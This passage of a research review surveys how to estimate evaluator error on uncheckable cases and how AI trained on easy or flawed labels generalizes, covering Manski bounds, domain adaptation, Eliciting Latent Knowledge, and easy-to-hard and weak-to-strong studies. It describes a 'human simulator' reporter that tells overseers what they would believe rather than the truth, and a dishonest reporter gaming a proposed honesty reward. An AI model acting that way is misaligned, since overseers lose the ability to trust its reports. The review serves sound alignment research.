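Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, limited the effect of these terms by stopping the sum at a random point and averaging over the possible stopping points. They proved that this gives accurate forecasts for new samples up to about log n times as large as the original sample of n, and that no method can forecast much further for every possible population. Because the logarithm grows slowly, increasing the original sample from 1,000 to 1,000,000 only doubles the forecast range, measured in multiples of the sample size.

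If researchers sort 1,000 known errors into kinds, they can use the same method to forecast how many new kinds the next 1,000 will contain. This works only if the new errors come from the same source as the old ones. Corbet's forecast was for more trapping in Malaya, and even a perfect count of Malayan butterflies would not determine how many species live in Brazil. Uncheckable cases may contain kinds of error that never occur in checkable ones, so forecasting their errors requires assuming that both groups produce the same kinds of error at similar rates.

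### Bounds on the overall error rate

Sometimes researchers can put limits on a quantity that they can't determine. Suppose evaluators give 1,000 verdicts, of which 800 are checkable, and checking shows that 5% of the 800 are wrong. That makes 40 errors. The other 200 verdicts could contain anywhere from 0 to 200 errors, so the total is between 40 and 240, and the overall error rate is between 4% and 24%. In general,

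overall error rate = (share checkable × error rate there) + (share uncheckable × error rate there).

The last term is unknown and can be anything from zero to the share of uncheckable cases, so the range is as wide as that share, here 20 percentage points. Manski introduced such limits for missing data in 1989, and economists now call them Manski bounds. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) defines a quantity as partially identified if the data are compatible with more than one value.

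*Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) applies the idea to the similar problem of how well reviewers would have judged papers that a different system might have sent them.

 The researchers filled in every missing score with the lowest possible value to get one limit, and with the highest to get the other.

Sampling error widens the range slightly. If the 5% came from checking 400 verdicts drawn at random from a much larger number, a 95% confidence interval for the overall error rate would run from about 2.6% to 25.4%. Checking more verdicts would shrink the extra 1.4 points at each end, but not the 20 points between them. These limits apply only to the overall rate. The error rate among the uncheckable verdicts could still be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

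The statistician William Cochran tried such worst-case limits in 1953 for surveys with missing answers, but gave them up because they were so often too wide to be useful, as *A First Course in Causal Inference* recounts. The usual alternative is to assume that the missing cases resemble the observed ones, which gives an overall error rate of exactly 5% in the example. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) warns that such an assumption may make conclusions much less credible. The loss of credibility is especially large here, since cases are uncheckable partly because they are hard.

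Weaker assumptions narrow the range without reducing it to a single number. Suppose the 800 checkable verdicts fall into three tiers: 400 easy ones with 4 errors (1%), 300 harder ones with 18 errors (6%), and the 100 hardest with 18 errors (18%). If the uncheckable cases are harder than all of these, and the error rate never falls as difficulty rises, then at least 18% of the 200 uncheckable verdicts are wrong. That adds at least 36 errors to the known 40, so the error rate across all 1,000 verdicts is at least 7.6%. Manski and Pepper study assumptions of this form in *More on Monotone Instrumental Variables*.

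| Assumption about the uncheckable verdicts | Their error rate | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% | 4% to 24% |
| At least as error-prone as the hardest checkable tier | 18% to 100% | 7.6% to 24% |
| The same, and no worse than guessing | 18% to 50% | 7.6% to 14% |
| The same, and at most twice the hardest tier's rate | 18% to 36% | 7.6% to 11.2% |
| Same error rate as the checkable verdicts | 5% | 5% |

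The assumption about difficulty raises only the lower limit. Developers who want to know how high the error rate could be need an assumption that lowers the upper limit, and such assumptions are harder to defend. The 50% limit, for instance, could be wrong because people do worse than guessing on yes-or-no questions that mislead most of them. The most precise figure in the table, 5%, lies outside the range that the difficulty assumption allows, so that assumption and the one behind the 5% figure can't both be true.

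The difficulty assumption is also questionable. A case can be impossible to check and still easy to judge correctly, as when mathematicians rightly expected the Riemann hypothesis to be true long before its proof in November 2026. More generally, stronger assumptions give more powerful conclusions that deserve less belief, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility in *Econometrics for credible policy choice under uncertainty*.

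### When the new cases come from a different distribution

An error model might seem able to handle a new mix of cases because it takes each case's features into account. Machine-learning researchers call this problem domain adaptation. The learner gets cases with known answers from one source and cases without answers from another, and must predict the missing answers.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examined three assumptions that might make this possible. Applied to error models, they are:

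- **Same relationship:** cases with the same features have the same chance of a wrong verdict in both groups.
- **Similar cases:** the two groups have a similar mix of features, as far as the rules under consideration can distinguish them.
- **A shared rule:** at least one of those rules predicts errors well in both groups.

Similar cases and a shared rule are enough together for learning to succeed. A different assumption is the most popular in practice, but combining it with only one of these two does not guarantee success, whatever algorithm the researchers use.

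An error model that uses only the length of an answer shows why. Suppose every checkable answer has fewer than 1,000 words and evaluators judge all of them correctly, while every uncheckable answer has at least 1,000. One possible rule is that evaluators never make mistakes, and another is that they are always wrong about answers of 1,000 words or more. Both rules fit the checkable cases perfectly, and whichever is true applies to both groups, so the first and third assumptions hold. But the data give no reason to prefer either rule. A model that is right about 70% of the uncheckable cases under one rule is right about only 30% under the other, so every model is wrong about at least half of these cases under one of the rules.

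Making checkable and uncheckable cases look alike doesn't ensure that a model trained on the first will predict errors in the second. In an example adapted from Ben-David and colleagues, the checkable answers all have an odd number of words and the uncheckable ones an even number, with the same range of lengths. Evaluators misjudge all the uncheckable answers and none of the checkable ones. A model that predicts errors from a length cutoff can barely distinguish the two groups, so it learns that evaluators are always right and is wrong about almost every uncheckable case. The example is artificial, but some unrecorded feature, such as whether a reliable source exists, could separate real cases just as completely.

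A common remedy is to give more weight to the checkable cases that most resemble the uncheckable ones. Ben-David and colleagues show that this can greatly improve predictions or make them much worse. Suppose checkable answers range evenly up to 2,000 words, and evaluators are right about all of them except those between 1,700 and 1,900 words. The uncheckable answers are all between 1,900 and 2,000 words. A model limited to a single cutoff would normally predict errors above 1,700 words, because that misclassifies only the checkable answers above 1,900 words. With extra weight on the longest answers, it would predict that evaluators are right about those. The weighting therefore changes every prediction about the uncheckable answers from wrong to right if evaluators judge those answers correctly, and from right to wrong if they don't. The checkable data are the same in both cases.

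Researchers can partly test whether checkable and uncheckable cases are similar by comparing their features, which requires no answers. To test whether both groups follow the same rule, they need some true answers from the uncheckable group. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues (2010) study how to combine a few such answers with many from the first group, but uncheckable cases provide none. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner found settings where cases without answers can still greatly reduce the number of labelled cases a learner needs, but only under strong assumptions about how the two groups are related.

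### Separating people's mistakes from their aims

Even complete knowledge of how people behave does not determine what they value. Suppose an evaluator always prefers answers with long lists of references. She may value references for their own sake, in which case she is making no mistake. Or she may want accurate answers and wrongly treat references as a sign of accuracy. Researchers need to know which explanation is true before they can correct her verdicts.

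Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't settle such questions. They describe a person by a reward, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns what she wants into behaviour and includes all her biases:

behaviour = planner(reward)

For any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour given that reward. One example is a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the reward is. Observing the person for longer doesn't help identify her reward, because the result holds even if researchers can predict what she would do in every situation.

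Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the explanation. Three absurd explanations of the evaluator turn out to be about as simple as any explanation can be:

- She wants nothing, and simply behaves this way.
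- She is perfectly rational, and wants to do exactly what she does.
- She is perfectly irrational, and wants to avoid everything she does.

Each absurd explanation needs little more than a description of the person's behaviour, which every explanation has to include in some form. A sensible explanation also has to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what she will pay, and why this bias seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A preference for simplicity therefore tends to favour the absurd explanations. It also can't rule out an explanation in which she wants the opposite of what she really wants and is bad at getting it, because reversing both the reward and the planner in the sensible explanation leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program.

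Armstrong and Mindermann prove the claim about the mirror image, assuming a reasonable programming language. They only conjecture that sensible explanations are complicated. In support, they point out that people from different cultures disagree about what is rational, and that even one person's view can change over time.

Asking the evaluator whether she was fooled doesn't by itself settle what she wants, because her answer is also behaviour. If she learns that the references were fake and says she was fooled, researchers can treat that as evidence of what she wants only if they assume that people's considered statements reflect their aims better than their quick choices do. Most people would accept that assumption, but they didn't derive it from her behaviour.

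The problem is more serious when the quality of an answer depends on people's values, as with advice or a plan for a city, than when the question is factual. Whether a program crashes, for example, doesn't depend on what anyone wants, so running it will reveal an evaluator's mistake.

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude the task is hopeless. People regularly judge one another's aims and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share some assumptions they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few modest ones, combined with enough data, would be sufficient. One example is that a quick verdict counts as an error when deliberation overturns it, at least where the question involves values.

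In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested two methods for learning people's biases, each based on a different assumption. The first assumes that researchers know what people want in some tasks. Researchers can learn people's biases from those tasks, then use them to work out what people want in other tasks. The second assumes that people are close to rational. Both methods also assume that people plan in the same way across similar tasks.

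Shah and colleagues used 12 simulated agents in place of people. The agents moved around a grid in search of rewards. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some misjudged the risk of slipping. Half of the agents also chose partly at random. A neural network learned how each agent planned by training on 7,000 examples with known rewards, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. They measured how much of the maximum reward an ideal planner would collect using the inferred rewards. The average was 89.5%, compared with 79.7% under the assumption that every agent was rational apart from random noise, and 67.0% under the assumption of perfect rationality.

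The method without known rewards did almost as well, at about 86%, when the network started as a model of a rational agent and then adapted. Without that starting point, it scored about 3%. Some of the drop may have occurred because the network was hard to train, but a drop is also what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument when nothing favours sensible explanations over absurd ones.

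Learning the biases also introduced errors, because the network was an imprecise planner. For a perfectly rational agent, an exact planning model scored 98.1%, while the network that learned from known rewards scored 86.9%. The exact model still scored at least 96% for four of the five biased agents that didn't choose at random, even though it wrongly assumed they were rational. But it scored only about 9% for two of the agents that chose partly at random. The harm from a false assumption about people's mistakes can therefore range from slight to severe.

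Known biases can even make people's aims easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away whichever reward she prefers, so an observer can't infer her preference from what she does. An optimist underestimates the danger and heads for the reward she likes better.

These experiments used simple simulated tasks, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that real people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. To apply the method to uncheckable cases, researchers would have to assume that evaluators make the same kinds of mistake there as in tasks where their aims are known.

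### Choosing assumptions

All these results show that extrapolation requires assumptions. They don't show that any particular assumption is false, or even unlikely. Proving that a quantity isn't identifiable takes only two possible explanations of the same data that give the quantity different values, and one of them may be far-fetched.

Researchers can partly test some assumptions. If the error rate falls from the third difficulty tier to the fourth, they should stop assuming that it never falls as difficulty increases. If it rises, the assumption holds for those two tiers, but the rate could still fall in the next one. Experiments on what causes errors, such as rewriting the same answers in different tones, can provide further evidence. *Inference with imputed data* concludes that no assumption offers a general solution to missing data, because which assumptions are credible depends on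 the setting.

Researchers can also work out how wrong an assumption would have to be to change a decision. In the example with 1,000 verdicts, suppose developers can accept an overall error rate of 10%. Errors in the checkable verdicts account for 4 percentage points, which leaves 6 for the uncheckable ones. Those make up a fifth of the total, so up to 30% of them can be wrong. The developers don't need to know the exact error rate among the uncheckable verdicts, but they need a reason to believe it is no higher than 30%, and the 800 checkable verdicts alone can't give them one.

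## Training AI only on cases that humans judge well

When developers have no reason to trust people's verdicts on cases no one can check, they can train a model only on cases that people judge reliably. They then use the model on harder cases and hope that what it learned carries over (easy-to-hard generalization).

### The case for easy examples

If a model learns the task itself from reliable labels, no one has to predict human error on hard cases, because its training includes no human verdicts on them. People often rely on ordinary software in this way. A programmer can test a multiplication program on three-digit numbers and then use it for thirty-digit numbers that she would probably get wrong by hand. She can also read the program and see that it uses the same method for both, but no one can yet do this fully with a trained model.

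The idea is more plausible for language models because they learn a great deal from text before anyone trains them on labels. A model may already be able to answer hard questions, and a few easy examples may be enough to show it that developers want correct answers. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) favour this explanation for their results over the possibility that the easy examples taught their models new skills.

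Labels for easy questions also tend to contain fewer mistakes. Hase and colleagues trained models on high-school or college science questions, deliberately corrupted some of the labels, and tested the models on college questions. They assumed that hard questions are mislabeled twice as often as easy ones. Once 10% of the high-school labels and 20% of the college labels were wrong, models trained on the high-school questions did better. Such error rates are realistic for difficult subjects, since experts disagreed with about 15% of the answer key for Humanity's Last Exam. Hard questions also cost more to label. When Hase and colleagues assumed they cost twice as much, spending the same budget on labels for easy questions gave better results on hard questions more often than not.

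Developers still have to decide which cases are easy. If all evaluators make the same error on a case that looks easy, the wrong label goes into training.

### Three rules that fit the easy cases

A model can get every easy case right without having learned to give true answers. At least three rules would earn it a perfect score:

| Rule the model might learn | Easy cases | Moderately hard cases | Uncheckable cases |
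|---|---|---|---|
| Give the quick verdict | Right | Often wrong | Unreliable |
| Give the deliberated verdict | Right | Right | Wrong wherever deliberation fails |
| Give the true answer, as far as the model knows it | Right | Right | Right, as far as the model knows |

Researchers can rule out the quick verdict by testing the model on moderately hard cases, but the other two rules give the same answers there. Those two differ only where deliberation fails, and no one has the answers needed to compare them in those cases.

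The argument behind this table comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. The report describes an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a camera in the vault will show after each of many possible plans, and people approve plans whose predicted video looks good. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow. One of these might replace the diamond with a fake, and the video would look just as good. To predict that video correctly, the system must have worked out somewhere in its calculations that the diamond would be gone.

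The developers therefore add a second component, called the reporter, which has access to those calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator puts into words what the system has worked out. The human simulator answers with what a person would believe after seeing the plan and the video. In simple scenes a person's belief is correct, so the two reporters give the same answer to every training question and earn the same score. If a plan swaps the diamond in a way that no person could detect, the direct translator will answer no and the human simulator will answer yes.

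Mistakes in the training labels favour the human simulator. If 10 of 1,000 labels are wrong because people misread the scene, a perfect human simulator matches all 1,000, while the direct translator matches only 990. Training the model to match the labels would then push it towards the wrong reporter.

Better labels rule out some reporters that imitate human judgment, but not all of them. Suppose one person operates the vault, tries to fool a second person who is watching, and then labels the scene truthfully. If a person could think of 100 flaws in the camera's software, the operator might use one of them while the observer checks three others and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer would give wrong answers in training. But one that imitates an observer patient enough to check all 100 flaws would still answer correctly in training, and would then miss an attack that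 relies on physics no person understands. If AI assistants taught people that physics, a reporter could imitate the best understanding people reach with the assistants' help. Each improvement gives the developers better verdicts to train on, but the reporter can still learn to imitate the deliberation that produced them.

Christiano and colleagues were looking for any plausible way the training could fail, so their argument shows only that a human simulator is possible, not that it is likely. At first sight, they thought it plausible that the training would produce an honest reporter, because translating what the system already knows may be the most natural way to answer. But translation may be the harder way if the system represents the world in terms that don't match human concepts.

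Training could include an extra reward that favours the direct translator, but such rewards are hard to design. One proposal in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* is to reward reporters whose answers are less predictable or more sensitive to changes in the system's internal state. A dishonest reporter could still do well by using the internal state as a source of randomness to choose among the situations that a person would consider possible after seeing the video. Its answers would vary as required without revealing the system's information about what happened.

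### Early results with language models

The first large experiments, in 2023 and 2024, were encouraging. Hase and colleagues used four sets of questions: school science, high-school and college science and mathematics, general-knowledge questions that require combining several facts, and mathematical word problems. They measured difficulty in seven ways, including school grade, experts' ratings, question length and the number of reasoning steps. Their main model was Meta's Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). In the simplest version, they put eight or ten solved examples in the prompt, all easy or all hard, and then asked hard questions.

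They scored the results with a ratio, in which every term is accuracy on the hard questions:

supervision gap recovered = (accuracy with easy examples − accuracy with no examples) / (accuracy with hard examples − accuracy with no examples)

For instance, if the model gets 50% right with no examples, 60% with hard examples and 58% with easy ones, easy examples recover 80% of the 10-point gain from hard ones. Hase and colleagues found that easy examples usually recovered between 70% and 100% of that gain. The examples did more than show the model the format of an answer, since its accuracy depended on their difficulty.

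The benefit shrank when the training questions were much easier than the test. For college questions, high-school examples recovered close to 100% of the gap. In another test with school science questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% and third-grade examples 57%. Third-grade science still helped a model answer college questions, but the trend suggests that the benefit may shrink further when the difference in difficulty is larger.

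Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, trained models to judge solutions as well as write them. They used MATH, a set of competition problems with five difficulty levels, and treated levels 1 to 3 as easy. They reasoned that judging a solution is often easier than finding one, so a judge trained on easy problems might remain useful on hard problems that the solver usually gets wrong. They trained reward models on the easy problems, in most cases to check each step of a solution, and then used them to score attempts at problems from all five levels.

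One way to use such a judge is weighted voting. Suppose a model writes ten solutions to a problem. Six reach answer A and get an average score of 0.2 from the judge, and four reach answer B and get an average of 0.6. Majority voting would choose A, but weighted voting adds up the scores for each answer and chooses B, by 2.4 to 1.2. Sun and colleagues found that weighted voting beat majority voting, with a larger advantage on harder problems. With 1,024 solutions per problem, a 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5% on a test of 500 problems of all difficulty levels.

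They also used the judge's scores as a reward for further training. A model with 7 billion parameters reached 34.0% on the same test, compared with 33.0% for the previous best model, which had trained on all five levels. Accuracy rose from 44.1% to 53.8% on the easy problems (levels 1 to 3), but only from 14.9% to 16.0% on the hard ones (levels 4 and 5), or roughly three more of about 260 problems. The evidence that a judge trained on easy problems helps with hard ones is therefore much stronger for voting than for training.

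The approach also worked on programming problems. A 34-billion-parameter model fully solved 10.7% of interview-level problems when a judge trained only on introductory problems chose the best of 16 attempts, compared with 6.0% when the model wrote a single answer without the judge.

### Success for the wrong reason

In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) showed that a model can generalize impressively and still have learned a mistaken rule. They trained reward models to pick which of two responses follows an instruction better, and tested them on 69 changes between the training and test material. In some, the test was just harder or on another subject. A model with 30 billion parameters that trained on easy visual logic puzzles picked the right response on much harder ones 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After training on Python programming,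 it picked the right response for 84% of questions about American history.

Clymer and colleagues then wrote test cases to find out what the models had learned. In a simplified example, the instruction is to name an animal that barks and not to answer in capital letters, even though an answer in capitals would earn $100. Models trained on ordinary instructions often preferred the response in capitals. They also favoured answers that repeated common misconceptions.

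One explanation is that the models had learned to recognise responses that resemble ordinary internet text. Good answers usually resemble it, so this rule works on most tests. Clymer and colleagues compared the 30-billion-parameter model with a crude rule that picks whichever response is more predictable as text. The model's choice matched the rule's on 70% of test cases and was correct on only 66%. The table of three rules is therefore incomplete, because a model can also learn a rule that matches neither human verdicts nor the truth.

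Clymer and colleagues tried seven methods of training or reading the models to fix this. The best method still did about as well as guessing, or worse, on six of the 15 changes they selected as most challenging. Larger models did better when the test was only harder or on another subject, but not on cases designed to expose a mistaken rule. That makes it risky to assume the problem will disappear as models improve.

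In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) came closer to separating a model's latent knowledge from its output. They trained 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a particular systematic error when it contained the name Bob. In the addition task, for example, the models learned to accept a sum for Bob only if its first digit was one too high, so 22 + 34 = 66 counted as true.

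The researchers then trained probes, simple formulas that predict the answer from a model's internal activity. They trained them only on Alice's easiest questions, which had correct answers, and tested them on Bob's hardest. They measured how often a probe rated a true statement above a false one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. For comparison, a probe trained to predict Bob's wrong answers scored 0.53, and one trained on correct answers to Alice's questions scored 0.87. The best probe trained only on Alice's easy questions scored 0.79 on Bob's hard ones, which closes about 75% of the gap between those two scores. When the test questions weren't harder than the training questions, the best probe closed 89%.

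So the models still contained the correct answer when they gave a wrong one, and easy questions were enough to recover most of it. This is probably the best early evidence against the fear that training will always produce the human simulator. But Mallen and colleagues had trained the models on correct answers for Alice, which gave the models a clear internal distinction that probes could detect. No one can supply those answers for uncheckable questions. The result also depended on which layer was probed, because probes on later layers sometimes reproduced Bob's errors.

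### Wider gaps in difficulty

Later experiments used finer measures of difficulty and found less generalization. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) collected the results of more than 4,000 language models on each of six standard sets of questions. They estimated each question's difficulty with item response theory, using the Rasch model with language models in place of students. They then sorted each set into ten equal groups, from easiest to hardest.

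They trained seven models, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine. They compared each score with the same model's score without the extra training. Training helped most on groups of similar difficulty, and the benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew. When the gap was large, some models did worse than before training. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, training on the easiest group helped with neighbouring groups, but the benefit shrank quickly from about the middle of the difficulty scale.

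The pattern varied by subject. Training on any group of school science questions made almost no difference to performance on any other group. On mathematical word problems, models from the Qwen family generalized moderately well, but Llama models mostly didn't. Training on hard questions instead often left performance on easy ones unchanged or made it worse.

In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on individual difficulty levels of MATH and found a different asymmetry. Models trained on hard levels also did well on easy problems, while models trained on easy levels struggled with hard ones. In one test, the models' average scores over all five levels were nearly identical, although their scores on individual levels differed substantially. A single average can therefore hide poor performance on hard problems after training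 on easy ones, which is the failure that matters for uncheckable cases.

More recent results are mixed in the same way. In *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* (2026), a model trained on Rubik's Cubes scrambled with up to three turns could also solve some scrambled with four or five. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that, for one small model, training on hard household tasks in a text-based simulation beat training on easy ones by 8.7 points. But in BabyAI, another simulated environment, training on easy tasks worked slightly better than training on hard ones, and training on easy tasks first and hard ones afterwards worked best. Developers who have no reliable labels for hard tasks can't do the second part of that training. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) found that models trained on only very easy or only very hard mathematics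 problems generally did worse than models trained on a varied mixture.

Checkable and uncheckable cases may differ in ways that matter more than difficulty. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on short planning problems. Most training methods also improved performance on longer problems, but they brought little or no improvement, and sometimes harm, when the problems were represented differently. An uncheckable case could differ from the training cases in both respects. For instance, judging whether a research programme will make AI systems safe differs from checking a calculation in more than length.

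### Tests without convenient data

Most of these experiments used data in which correctness was the most obvious difference between answers, right and wrong answers were about equally common, and every question had an answer. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) removed these conditions one at a time. They tested both probes trained on easy labels and methods that use no labels. The methods without labels rely on consistency, for example by looking for internal activity that takes opposite values for "yes" and "no" answers to the same question. The easy labels were for simple statements that one number is larger than another.

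The researchers first tested a misleading feature. Each math problem came with one correct and one incorrect solution, and the prompt named a character who agreed with one of them, chosen at random. The character's opinion didn't help identify the correct solution, but including it reduced the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually reduced accuracy by less than 5 points and a change of tense by less than 2, perhaps because these features were less prominent to the model. The researchers also asked for the factual accuracy of political statements, but almost every method sorted the statements more by political leaning than by truth.

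Canavan and colleagues next tested whether the methods could distinguish malicious computer commands from safe ones when 99% or all of the training commands were safe, as might happen in real monitoring. Methods that learned from those commands scored at most 0.75 on the same scale that Mallen and colleagues used. The probe trained on comparisons of numbers scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model, because it never used the unbalanced data. With an 8-billion-parameter model, however, it scored only 0.67, so developers couldn't rely on this method without testing it on their particular model.

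The last test mixed mathematical solutions with political opinions that have no factual answer. A good method should give confident scores to the mathematics and intermediate ones to the opinions. Every method based on easy labels or no labels was about as confident about the opinions as about the mathematics, or only slightly less confident. Developers therefore could not have relied on a model's confidence to identify questions beyond its abilities. According to a shorter account on Anthropic's research blog, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), one method classified every politically liberal answer as correct.

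No method was reliable on any of the three challenges, and combining easy labels with consistency checks only partly helped. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the tests were artificial. They did not try retraining the whole model on easy labels, which might do better than a probe. The models also had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

### Why the results differ

The gap in difficulty between training and test questions explains part of the disagreement. Hase and colleagues mostly compared easy and hard questions from the same set, and found a decline when they tried a wider gap. Kordi and colleagues divided questions into ten levels of difficulty, which let them measure much wider gaps. The two results are compatible if easy examples help with somewhat harder questions but gradually stop helping as the gap grows.

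The studies also measured difficulty in different ways. Hase and colleagues mainly used what people find hard, while Kordi and colleagues used what language models find hard and found little connection between the two. The number of reasoning steps correlated at 0.49 with difficulty for models on word problems, but at −0.08 on competition mathematics. Questions that are easy for people may therefore include many that are hard for models, and training on them would cover a wider range of difficulty for models than the word "easy" suggests.

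Both kinds of difficulty matter for overseeing AI, because human difficulty determines which labels are reliable and model difficulty probably affects how well the training carries over. The method looks most promising for tasks that are hard for people but easy for models, such as keeping track of thousands of details in a long document, and least promising for tasks that are hard for both.

A third difference is how much the models could already do. Hase and colleagues mostly used a model not yet trained to follow instructions, so a few examples could help a lot. Kordi and colleagues started with models already trained to answer questions, which left less for the extra training to bring out.

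The two groups also measured success differently. Suppose a model gets 50% of hard questions right before training and 51% after training on either easy or hard examples. Easy examples then recover 100% of the gap by Hase and colleagues' measure, but add one percentage point by Kordi and colleagues' measure. A high recovery rate means only that easy examples work nearly as well as hard ones, and hard ones may not help much. The ratio also becomes erratic when the gap is small. In one of Mallen and colleagues' tasks, the scores at the two ends of the gap were 0.89 and 0.93, and the probe that did best overall recovered about −100% of the gap.

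The training method also matters. Kordi and colleagues trained models to reproduce correct answers. In the planning experiments, this was the only method that failed to improve performance on longer problems, while reinforcement learning did better. But Chen and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, and their models still struggled to generalize from easy problems to hard ones, so the method can't fully explain the results.

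### Known answers as a substitute for unknown ones

All these experiments tested models on questions whose answers researchers already had. Mallen and colleagues point out that this was unavoidable, because progress can't be measured without the answers. Success on such questions provides some evidence about performance on questions no one can check, and a simple calculation shows how much.

Suppose researchers initially consider the three rules in the table equally likely. They test a model on 200 moderately hard cases where quick verdicts are right 60% of the time, and it gets nearly all of them right. That practically rules out the quick-verdict rule and raises the probability that the model gives true answers from one-third to one-half. Another 10,000 cases of the same kind would leave the probability at one-half, because a model that gives deliberated verdicts would do equally well on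 them.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own work, since a language model could do well on all of their tasks by imitating human judgement. Hase and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to questions that no amount of human effort can reliably answer, such as unsolved scientific problems. They also couldn't rule out that some of the test questions, with answers, were in their models' pretraining data. Even if a particular question wasn't in that data, experts' explanations of how to solve similar ones may have been. For an uncheckable question, the available explanations may all contain the same mistake.

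The most informative test cases would be questions that people got wrong after careful deliberation and that something other than human judgement later settled. For example, many researchers expected the exponent of matrix multiplication to be 2, but Maier reports that OpenAI's proof put it at 9/4. Researchers could take a model that had learned only from text older than the proof, train it to judge easy mathematical claims, and then ask it whether the exponent is 2. If it answered yes, it might be repeating what experts believed.

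But the model might also not know the answer. Before the proof, even a model that gives its best estimate of the truth would have had good reason to say 2, so a wrong answer wouldn't show which rule the model had learned. Researchers need cases where they can show that the model has information people lack. Clymer and colleagues suggest tasks at which language models already outperform people, such as predicting the next word of a text. Researchers could also give a model the full results of an experiment, give human judges a misleading summary, and check whether the model reports what the results imply or what the judges would conclude.

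Such tests could expose a model that imitates human judgement, but a model that passes them could still be dishonest on other subjects. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using a model to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. Developers have no correct labels for such cases, so they might not discover that the method doesn't work until it has failed catastrophically.

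## Training AI on flawed judgements

Developers who use only reliable labels have to leave out every case that people often misjudge. They could instead train a model on people's flawed judgements of those cases and hope that it becomes more accurate than those people (weak-to-strong generalization). A strong model may already know how to do the task, so flawed labels might be enough to show it what developers want. But training on these labels also rewards the model for repeating the mistakes, so its accuracy depends on how much it learns to do the task rather than copy the mistakes.

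### A weak model in place of the evaluator

To measure the effect, researchers need true answers and a student that is clearly more capable than its teacher. In 2023 few models were clearly more capable than people, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, let a weak model play the part of the human evaluator. Their experiment at OpenAI had three steps:

1. Train a small model, the teacher, on the true answers to half of the cases, then have it label the other half.
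2. Train a large model, the student, on the teacher's labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on the true answers. Its accuracy is the ceiling, or how well the student could do with perfect labels.

They summarized the result in one number:

performance gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher gets 60% right, and the student gets 70% but would have got 80% if trained on true answers (the ceiling), the student has recovered (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5 of the gap. A student that copied its teacher exactly would score 0, and one that reached the ceiling would score 1.

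All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest. Students almost always beat their teachers, but by very different amounts:

| Task | What the student had to do | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Answer yes or no, for example about science or ethics | Over 0.2 even with very weak teachers, and often over 0.5 for the largest students |
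| Chess puzzles | Find the best move | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, but up to 0.4 or more when teacher and student were close in size |
| Chatbot answers | Predict which of two answers a person preferred | About 0.1, and almost never over 0.2 |

The chatbot task most closely resembles how developers use human verdicts, and it had the worst results. It also treated people's preferences as the true answers. A student that closed the whole gap would only have matched a model trained on human verdicts, so this task couldn't show whether a student can overcome human error.

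Burns and colleagues improved some of these results. On chess, they used a chain of models, each teaching a slightly larger one. This helped the largest students most, but it did little for the language questions and nothing for the chatbot task. On the chatbot task, training the student first on the text of the conversations, without the preferences, raised the recovered share of the gap by 0.1 to 0.2.

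### Letting the student overrule its teacher

When the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it began to learn the teacher's mistakes. On the language questions, stopping training when accuracy peaked would have recovered another 15% of the gap, but researchers can find that peak only if they have the true answers.

Burns and colleagues therefore changed what the student learns from. Their method, the auxiliary confidence loss, mixes the teacher's answer with the student's own:

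target = (1 − α) × teacher's answer + α × student's answer

The weight α on the student's own answer starts at 0 and rises to 0.75 for the largest students. Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student leans towards "yes". The method rounds the student's answer up to 1, so at α = 0.75 the target becomes 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. Training then pushes the student towards "yes", although the teacher gave "no" the higher probability.

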